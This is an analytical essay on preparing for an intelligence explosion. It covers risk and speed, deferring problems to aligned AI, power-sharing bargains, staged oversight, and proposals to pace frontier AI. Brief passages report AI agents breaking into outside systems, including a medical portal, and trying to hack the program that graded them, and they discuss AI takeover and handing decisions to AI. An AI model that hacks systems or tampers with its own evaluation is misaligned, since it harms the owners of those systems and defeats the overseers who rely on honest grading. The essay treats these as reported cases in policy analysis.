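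Speed may make no difference to transition risk. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are just as dangerous in total whether they take 50 years or five. Similarly, drawing balls faster from Bostrom's urn of inventions doesn't change their colours. But running experiments close together could make each one more dangerous, for instance if the same inspectors had to watch all ten at once.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ. The transition risk per year is proportional to speed^ζ. A faster society spends less time on a given stretch, so the total risk over that stretch is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 1.3, going ten times as fast doubles it. The table combines this second case with the state risk above, assuming that transition risk also adds up to 10% at the original speed.

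| Speed | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20 | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 1% | 20% | 21% |

In this example, the safest speed is about 2.5 times the original one, and going ten times as fast is slightly riskier than not speeding up. The inputs are invented, but the outcome matches a general result in a later version of the paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If crowded experiments are riskier, the safest rate of growth may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, this rate "may easily be high".

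Wealth strengthens the case for speed because richer people have more to lose and are less affected by a small cut in consumption, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall as a society gets richer. But this assumes that governments respond sensibly and in time, which is doubtful if technology speeds up and institutions don't keep up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can then go wrong. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as safety policies improve. This factor is proportional to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the risks over all future time have a finite sum, so civilisation has some chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 and safety policies improve no faster than before, the sum becomes infinite and the chance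 of lasting survival falls to zero. This is an extreme result from a simple formula, but the assumption that safety policies don't speed up with technology is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of human institutions.

Reaching superintelligence sooner also gains little if the present situation is fairly safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an estimate that nuclear war has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. At that rate, waiting another ten years would add a risk of only about 0.01%. The essay concludes that delaying superintelligence would lower total risk, but much of the expected benefit comes from reducing the danger of AI itself, and that benefit would be smaller in a world that avoids an AI takeover.

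The balance would change once many people could make a deadly virus. Each year without good defences might then be very dangerous, so developing them quickly could save many lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines and discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce the risk more than changing the pace of all research.

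## Whether an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest

Moving faster would bring superintelligent help sooner, and some people expect this help to be so good that society should leave every problem except alignment until it arrives. Leaving a problem until an aligned superintelligence can help to solve it is called deferral. The case for deferring everything but alignment builds on the all-or-nothing view:

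1. If people build a misaligned superintelligence, it will take over, and their other problems will no longer matter.
2. If they build an aligned one, it will solve the other problems far better than people could today.
3. So only alignment deserves work now.

The argument for leaving the other problems to an aligned superintelligence is serious because far more labour would be available then. Suppose 100 people spend five years working out how to govern some future technology. A million AI researchers, each as good as a person and ten times as fast, could do the same 500 person-years of work in 26 minutes. They would also know what the technology looked like, which the 100 people had to guess. Those people could instead have worked on alignment, the one problem that has to be solved before an aligned superintelligence can exist.

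MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the argument as a general rule but think deferral is sometimes right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist searching for drugs by hand helps patients only until the AI catches up. In mathematics, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Generations of mathematicians had tried before them, and anyone who wanted only the proof could have waited. Deferral suits drugs and theorems because they can still be found later and a laboratory or a computer can check the result, which is true of few political problems.

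### Help that comes too late

The second premise assumes that AI will be able to help before the problems arise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this in the case of public debate, because AI may be able to disrupt debate before governments can use AI to manage the disruption.

A more general reason to expect harmful abilities to come first is that AI has improved fastest at tasks with quick, clear feedback. A hacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken into a network, but a government may need years to learn whether advice on regulating such agents was good. In 2026, AI models broke into a hardened test network while AI agents were still failing at open-ended research.

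Human takeover is another problem that could come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of AI takeover, because a president using AI would start with an army and a political office, which an AI system acting alone would lack. A more capable AI built after a successful coup would be little help, because it would belong to the people who had seized power.

Rivals may also act before an aligned superintelligence exists to help. *Alignment is not enough* imagines a company, Onus, that has an AGI and a certificate guaranteeing that it is aligned. The essay argues that Onus must plan what happens next before it reaches that point, because of how others will react. For example, a government that expected Onus to keep all the power for itself might attack its data centres before the AGI was finished.

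### Chances that close early

Some problems that will arise late are easier to solve early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has been in force for almost 60 years, so rules agreed in 2027 could still apply when companies start mining asteroids.

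Leaders also need time to learn, and replacing them takes time. A minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion when it begins may not understand it well enough to judge the AI's advice. Heads of government and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office long before. A superintelligence could give a reckless president excellent advice, but voters would still have to wait until the next election to replace the president.

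### A fifth for certain

Some agreements are also possible only before it becomes clear who is winning. The United States and China could agree to share power while neither knew which of them would otherwise dominate, just as people can insure a house against lightning only before it is struck. Philosophers call this sort of ignorance a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's idea of choosing fair rules without knowing one's own place in society.

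MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling everything. This depends on how much the country values each additional unit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Moorhouse, gives an example in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps one. Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. One unit is worth 0, and 10,000 units are worth 4.

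For a country with a 20% chance of winning, the gamble has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the same as getting 10^0.8, or about six, units for certain. A guaranteed fifth of the total would give it 2,000 units, more than 300 times as many. For its rival, with an 80% chance, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 1,585 units, so it would also be much better off with a guaranteed 8,000.

The same method shows what happens if the two countries value resources differently from this.

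| How both sides value resources | Least the 20% side would accept | Least the 80% side would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 0.06% | 16% | 84% |
| By their square root | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| In proportion | 20% | 80% | Nothing |
| By their square | 45% | 89% | No deal possible |

In the first two rows, each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before, so both sides gain from a deal. This is a reasonable description of a government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich, since a fifth of an enormous economy would be plenty. But someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible values a second galaxy as much as the first, and so gains nothing from the deal. The last row describes a ruler who cares most about total victory and would refuse any split the rival could accept.

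A leader who is confident of winning also has little reason to share. With logarithmic values and even odds, each side would accept as little as a 1% share. A side with a 90% chance of winning would require at least 40%, and one with a 99% chance would require at least 91%. Both sides would accept an equal split only if each had between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on their odds of winning. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand a share of at least 63%, so no division could satisfy both. This assumption is a serious weakness, because governments on both sides of a war have often expected to win.

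If they do agree on the odds, both lose by delaying. Suppose the odds are even today, and news over the next year will raise one side or the other to a 90% chance. The amount left over to share will then fall from 98% of the total to 60%, whichever side is ahead. A side that is already ahead may want to wait for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share to settle now.

### Keeping the winner to the bargain

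Once one country can take everything, its promise to leave a fifth for the other is only as reliable as the means of enforcing it. Sanctions and a bad reputation wouldn't deter a government that no longer needed anyone else. Moorhouse considers several ways to enforce the bargain.

Two rival countries could agree to grow at the same pace and punish small violations before either got far ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Such an agreement would fail if one side could build a decisive technology in secret.

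Each country could instead install AI systems that would damage its own economy or army if it broke the agreement. The other country would have to inspect these systems and be sure nobody had tampered with them. The two could also build a joint AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either country, but whoever captured that force would win everything.

Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced but is more hopeful than not. That seems optimistic, because the two countries would have to trust untested machinery with everything they had, and install it before either was far ahead. If one government waited for a superintelligence to design the perfect treaty, its rival might by then be too far ahead to have any reason to sign.

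A temporary deal would commit both sides to less. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a country that was much stronger when the deal expired could demand better terms, so both countries might race to become the stronger one. A similar bargain within one country is easier to enforce while its courts and elections still work. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules against a small group seizing the government, but anyone who later expected to belong to such a group would oppose them.

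### Who gets the help, and who listens

A superintelligence that can solve a problem won't necessarily be used to solve it. If only the heads of a few AI companies have access to it, they will decide which problems it works on. If it does whatever its user asks, a politician could use it to win the next election rather than to improve the health service.

Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. An AI company could please such officials by selling them a model that always agrees with them. Procurement and data privacy rules could keep even a willing minister from using the best AI during a crisis.

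One proposal is to let AI make the decisions. In September 2026 Forethought published a discussion between Moorhouse and Matthew Adelstein, who thinks this is the most likely route to a great future. Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AI could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than any human leader. He thinks people who only consulted it would probably reject the advice they most needed, such as a warning that they were mistreating digital minds. He compares keeping a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

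Chess players agree on what counts as winning, which weakens the comparison with chess. Surgery may be a better comparison. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent, partly because the patient has to live with the result.

Adelstein doesn't propose handing over power soon. AI would first need to show that it wasn't scheming, was good at philosophy, and had stable preferences but would revise its values for good reasons. It would also need a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company. Governments could require models from several firms to agree on a plan, to prevent one firm from building its own interests into the AI. This is a sensible precaution, although models trained on mostly the same text may make the same mistakes.

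Adelstein would like people to have a legal way to take power back if the handover happened early. But this would require the cooperation of an AI that controlled the courts and the army, so it would offer little protection if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Someone would also have to design the tests and the legal process before the handover. So even this proposal, which gives AI more power than almost any other, doesn't support working only on alignment.

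### Questions that intelligence may not settle

People might disagree about what to ask for even if they trusted the AI completely. Suppose a superintelligence offers a choice between two worlds. One has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and the other has a trillion people with a welfare of 5 each. According to the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's welfare, the second world is five times as good (5 trillion against 1 trillion).

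Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, the first world scores 900 billion and the second scores minus 5 trillion. A superintelligence could do both sums instantly, but people also need to know which theory, if either, is right.

In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans seem to have made some progress in philosophy, although evolution didn't select them for it. He suggests that human philosophers could pick out AI systems that reason slightly better than they do, and those systems could then judge the next generation. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce.

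In the Forethought discussion, Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Mistakes could build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a better successor, the chance of ten good choices in a row would be about 60%. A later generation might correct an earlier error, but it might also have learned to admire the same bad arguments.

Adelstein finds a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the best performers about ethics. This would help weed out careless reasoning. But two equally good forecasters can disagree about whether a trillion barely happy lives are better than 10 billion very happy ones, and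 no forecast will show which of them is wrong.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* is more pessimistic, and argues that developers can't train AI to do good philosophy if they don't know how to judge it. This is slightly overstated, since philosophers can at least agree that some arguments are bad. But if moral disagreement might persist after any amount of reasoning, people will need ways to live with it. One way would be to divide power between countries with different values, which is another reason to attempt the bargain early.

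### Alignment may never be finished

Deferral also assumes that alignment will be solved at some point and that people can then turn to everything else. In a November 2026 paper, Großmann argues that this point may never come, because alignment is not well defined, not solvable in general and not sufficient.

Alignment is hard to define because people want different things, and what they want changes. AI could cause some of that change. If years of talking to chatbots made people more willing to accept AI authority, a system that had once seemed too controlling might later count as aligned.

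The claim that alignment is unsolvable rests partly on results in computer science. No procedure can always determine whether a sufficiently general program will behave as required on every input. These results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and engineers can still certify a particular autopilot. But a system that goes wrong once in a million decisions will go wrong a thousand times a day if it makes a billion decisions a day.

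AI systems that behave well individually can behave less ethically when they work together. In one experiment that Großmann cites, researchers built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. The experiment doesn't show that perfectly aligned agents would behave this way, because nobody had established that each agent was aligned.

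Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that society already needs. The paper's title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is stronger than its evidence, since an AI adviser could be extremely useful without a mathematical guarantee. But if alignment improves gradually and always needs more work, there will be no obvious time to start on the deferred problems.

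### Should alignment still come first?

Other critics think MacAskill and Moorhouse are too relaxed about alignment. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and argued that this outweighs every other concern. The commenter thought nobody had shown that aligning a superintelligence is possible, so the only way to avoid a takeover was not to build one. Without a superintelligence, most of the other problems would never arise.

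Moorhouse replied that a problem can undermine everything else without deserving all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin the wedding, but couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. The commenter objected that crashes are unlikely, whereas AI takeover is the likely outcome.

Both have a point, because the best use of effort depends on the chance of a takeover and on what the extra work would achieve. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a takeover and 0 with one. A team can either cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point or make the future 2% better if there is no takeover. The first option always adds 1. If the chance of a takeover is 15%, the second adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, so it is better. If the chance is 90%, it adds only 0.2. The two options are equal at 50%, roughly the figure Christiano gives for the fastest path to advanced AI.

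The 2% is invented, and nobody knows how much such a team could achieve. But the example shows why people who agree about the problems can disagree about priorities, and why someone can think other problems deserve work now without wanting less work on alignment. Moorhouse himself called the amount of work on preventing AI takeover "embarrassingly inadequate".

*Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* argues that a pause would give people more time to work on both alignment and the other problems, so they wouldn't have to choose between them. One commenter on it was puzzled that people who write about the other problems seldom support a pause, while people who support a pause seldom mention those problems. A pause also puts the problems off, but it leaves them to people with more time instead of to a superintelligence.

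### What to put off

A problem is fairly safe to defer if good help from AI will arrive before the harm does, the best solutions will still be available then, and whoever controls the AI will want to use those solutions. If any of these conditions is doubtful, at least part of the work should begin now.

| Problem | Will help come first? | Will the best solutions still be available? | Will those in control want them? | What to do |
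|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for atomically precise manufacturing | Probably, as the technology should come late | Mostly | Probably | Defer most of it, but train a few experts |
| Preventing an AI-enabled coup | Probably not | No, because likely winners will resist limits | Not after a successful coup | Begin now |
| Dividing up other star systems | Yes, if nobody launches probes early | Only if nobody has claimed them | Unclear | Defer the division, but agree now to wait |

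In the last case, people can defer the problem only if they do some work first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or without wide approval. Governments could then take as long as they liked to decide, with a superintelligence's help, what a fair division would be. They would need to sign the agreement before anyone was ready to launch, because a country whose probes were already on their way would have little reason to join.

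## Preparing for known and unknown problems

An agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system would address one problem that people can already describe, but it would not help against a new virus. Ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air are more general because they work on most airborne germs, including unknown ones. Extra doctors and laws that are easy to correct are more general still, because they could help with problems nobody has thought of.

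If a problem arrives, a measure aimed at it usually does more good than a general one. Suppose a government can either remove 80% of the harm from one specific problem or build a general capacity that removes 10% of the harm from every problem of about that size. The general capacity is better if society faces more than eight such problems. General preparation therefore becomes more attractive when a century's worth of problems might arrive in a decade.

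### Detection and reserves

Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. This could reveal a new virus even if no one knew what to look for. Apart from the expense of the equipment, the main drawback is false alarms. If such a system checked a city every week and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, it would raise about five false alarms in ten years, perhaps with only one real outbreak in that time. Officials who closed the schools each time would soon lose public support, so the first response to an alarm should be something easy and undisruptive, such as a second test.

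Detection works badly for changes with no clear beginning, like the gradual loss of bargaining power. It also fails if the people who notice a problem don't have to tell anyone. OpenAI knew for four weeks that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal before it told the Australian government.

Spare capacity helps because many different emergencies require the same resources, such as hospital beds, electricians and money. But it looks like waste until an emergency comes. In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals, thousands of ventilators and millions of masks in case of a pandemic. In 2011 it stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved less than $6 million a year, and the state no longer had the hospitals when COVID arrived. A reserve can also run out if several crises draw on it at once. Money is more flexible than ventilators, but hiring and training nurses takes time.

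### Decisions people can undo

Legislators can make a law expire after a few years unless they renew it. This lets them act before they fully understand a technology, but they have to repeat the debate, and businesses are left unsure what the rules will be. Legislators can also start renewing laws out of habit. The US Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in March 2006.

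Another method is to start with close supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

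If no serious error occurs in the first 100 patients, the physicians can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. If none occurs in the first 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk is probably tolerable for skin creams but wouldn't be for insulin.

This method gets harder to use when technology changes quickly, because the results from those 500 patients are evidence only about the version of the AI that treated them. Suppose it takes ten weeks to treat 500 patients, and the company replaces its model every eight weeks. The pilot never reaches its last stage if each version has to start again from the first patient, but if new versions can continue from where the last one stopped, patients soon get prescriptions from a version that no physician has supervised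 closely. A regulator could have each new version redo the old cases and ask a physician to review only those where its choice differed. That would take hours instead of weeks, though it would miss errors on kinds of patients the old cases didn't include.

Staged oversight also depends on failures being small and separate. One bad prescription harms one patient, and physicians can learn from it. But an army that automated its units one at a time would find out whether they could shoot accurately without finding out whether they would all join a coup.

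### Dispersed power and AI tools for reasoning

Dispersing power limits the damage any single bad decision can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within each country. This would mean duplicating expensive factories and putting dangerous abilities in more hands. Dispersal also gives less protection than it seems to if the separate parts share a hidden weakness, as when 20 ministries buy from 20 suppliers that all resell the same model.

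Better collective reasoning could help with almost any problem, including choosing which problems to work on. In 2026, Forethought published several proposals for AI tools to improve "collective epistemics" (how groups work out what is true) and "strategic awareness", along with "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools for individuals. A collective epistemics tool might trace a claim in a minister's speech back to the study it came from and show what the study found. A strategic awareness tool might continually forecast a rival's intentions and publish how often its past forecasts came true. An angel-on-the-shoulder tool might warn a president that an order they are about to sign would be hard to reverse.

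MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start testing such tools now, so that they are widely used by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. This makes sense, because a government that first tries an AI adviser during a crisis has no track record to judge it by. But the people who most need a tool's warnings may be the least likely to use it. If everyone relied on one tool, they would also share its mistakes, and its owner would have a great deal of influence.

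Better forecasting can also help a general plan a war, so it matters which abilities developers improve first. Forethought argues that international AI projects should limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. These abilities may be hard to separate, since a model that weighs evidence well enough to forecast elections can probably also choose which AI experiment to run next.

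Forethought's 2026 series also includes a piece called *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several examples of work that people could begin now. Officials could remove rules that make it needlessly hard to use advanced AI in government, and lawyers could start designing the institutions that will handle property claims in space and the rights of digital minds. These projects need no new technology and could save months when the decisions become urgent, because a parliament can amend a draft much faster than it can write one.

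### Adapting to AI that people already have

A government can try to control which AI systems companies build and who gets them, but this becomes harder as more companies and countries build them. Such controls also block good uses along with bad ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends adaptation as well, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. It groups adaptation measures into those that avoid harmful uses, those that defend against them and those that remedy their effects. The table applies this framework to the paper's three illustrations, with examples added for this report.

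| | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Punish campaigns that secretly use AI persuaders | Warn voters that an AI may present only one side | Hold the vote again |
| Cyberterrorism | Cut off attackers' access to money | Repair flaws in software quickly | Restore data from offline copies |
| Losing control to AI decision-makers | Reserve some decisions for people | Require a second approval for large actions | Keep staff who can do the job by hand |

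Several partial measures can together prevent most of the harm. If the first measure prevents half of all attacks, the second stops 80% of the rest, and the third halves the damage from those that succeed, only 5% of the harm remains. But this works only if the measures fail independently. Remedies can also be disruptive. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign, and Romanians had to wait until May for a new vote.

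Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle in which, roughly, people identify a risk, work out a response and put it into practice. Each new capability requires another round. Between April and December 2026, AI models went from beating the British testers' weakly defended network to beating their hardest one. A hospital that began a one-year programme in April to defend itself against that month's models would have been only two thirds of the way through by December. Adaptation can keep up only if the cycle gets faster or AI progress slows.

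### A convention with a trigger

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. One way to deal with this slowness is for institutions to make some decisions in advance.

Forethought has sketched a plan for an international convention on the intelligence explosion. Governments would agree beforehand on a threshold that marks the explosion's start. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for a month at that point and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI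 development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds and anything else that had come up by then.

The convention would set a date within a gradual process, giving politicians a moment to act and research groups something to prepare for. The pause would also come when AI could help with the drafting and the signs of an intelligence explosion were clear. Forethought acknowledges that the plan would be useless if the explosion took only days, and risky if the leading country was less than a month ahead. It also acknowledges that the United States would probably have the final say and might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. It presents the idea as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to pursue.

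A month is very little time to agree on so many treaties, given that mathematicians needed nine months to agree on the Leiden declaration. The founders of the United Nations finished its charter in about two months in 1945, but they began with a draft that the great powers had written the year before. Forethought likewise expects most of the work to be done before the convention, which would mainly serve as a deadline. Setting that deadline is a good reason to plan a convention, even if the month itself achieved little.

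One commenter worried that politicians might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. The commenter also thought that some countries might offer larger concessions if they expected never to have to make them. This helps the negotiators at first, but those countries would have a strong motive to back out once the experts announced that the threshold had been crossed.

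### Has AI already done half the work?

One natural trigger would be AI doing half of the labour in machine-learning research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to measuring this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by well-specified tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

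If AI does a share s of the work instantly, people finish the rest in 1 − s of the original time, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A speed-up of 1.7 then means AI does about 41% of the work. But research also needs computing power. If labour has a weight of 0.7 and equipment a weight of 0.3, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, AI must do about 53% of the work to produce the same speed-up.

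| Way of counting | AI's share | Has it reached half? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up, if only labour matters | 41% | No |
| Speed-up, if equipment matters too | 53% | Yes |
| Code added to Anthropic's systems | More than 80% | Yes |

The last figure, from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), is the easiest to collect and the least informative, because typing code is only part of research. The other two are very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, which puts AI's share between about 19% and 58% even on the first method. A panel of experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI had already crossed the threshold.

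The panel would also depend on the companies for its evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying that the data could help competitors, and each company still decides how much access to give evaluators. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators are getting less than that in practice, because companies have trade secrets to protect. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could also change how it calculates the figure that triggers one. For a trigger of this kind, the panel would need a legal right to inspect research records and a definition that the companies didn't write.

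Waiting until AI does half the work could be too late, depending on what has to happen afterwards. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If the human share of the work halved every six months, AI's share would rise from 50% to 63% during an 11-week investigation like METR's, before any invitations to a convention had gone out. That might leave enough time for a convention with drafts ready, but not for negotiations that started from scratch. It would be safer to use two triggers, starting to draft when AI does a quarter of the work and pausing when it does half. Drafting too early would do little harm, so a rough measurement would be enough for the first trigger.

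### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. In a statement that TheZvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI similarly said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that this time had come, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of the time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can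 learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two would now be very useful and would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and their companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help develop the next one.

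Anthropic also decided on its own to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could be longer, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

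Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A waiting period does more, because it slows the feedback loop in which each AI model helps build the next.

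| Waiting period, if applied throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but they are still useful for comparing the measures. Two months is also short for a government. It is about 4% of the time taken by an institution that needs four years to settle a major question.

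Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. In October, before its shares began trading, it told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it later presented the delay as a safety measure. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its complaint is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants the law to require. The voluntary steps may be most valuable as practice, since companies will learn what a waiting period disrupts before one becomes compulsory.

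### A long halt or an early start

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group's plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, which would give our four-year institution time for about three decisions. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would also halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI.

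Amodei still rejects a halt because of authoritarian rivals and because people would lose AI's benefits. The second reason is partly personal, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Semafor's *View* argues that today's AI could support years of growth even if frontier development stopped, so a pause would sacrifice less. But it also says the AI Futures Project's plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, with world leaders suddenly putting politics and greed aside.

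The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated, at least for a short slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs, proven methods and leaked secrets, so if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less to learn from. It concludes that limits on American computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. This supports a waiting period of a few months but not a unilateral halt of many years, because Chinese companies could eventually do the research themselves.

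The opposite idea is to start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it happens more slowly. Computing power for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year in early 2025. If developers stopped improving software for three years while computing power kept growing at that rate, they would resume with about 16 times as much of it, enough to run 16 times as many AI researchers immediately. If they started sooner, a shortage of chips would slow the AI researchers down. The same changes would be spread over more years, so society would face fewer of them at once.

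Starting early has a major drawback, because society would face the first changes with less preparation and with AI that is less well understood. It also fails if early AI researchers quickly find ways to make better use of the chips they have. A halt that limits chips as well as software would prevent the build-up of chips without an early start, and Scher and colleagues' treaty includes such limits. The argument for starting early therefore mainly counts against halts that let chip production continue. By December 2026 the argument had also become much less useful in practice, because AI was already speeding up AI research.

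### Bad rules, autocrats and faster races

Early rules can lock in mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, after three years developers could train an equally capable model with a 27th of that amount, and the presumption would no longer apply. European lawmakers anticipated this and let the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. Rules about process, such as a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, tend to stay useful longer than rules about particular machines, but they can become mere formalities. TheZvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around.

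Emergency powers can also help autocrats. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI company and so has an interest in lighter regulation, objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the regulators who could shut it down. The objection is serious because a president who could stop any training run could stop every company except a friendly one.

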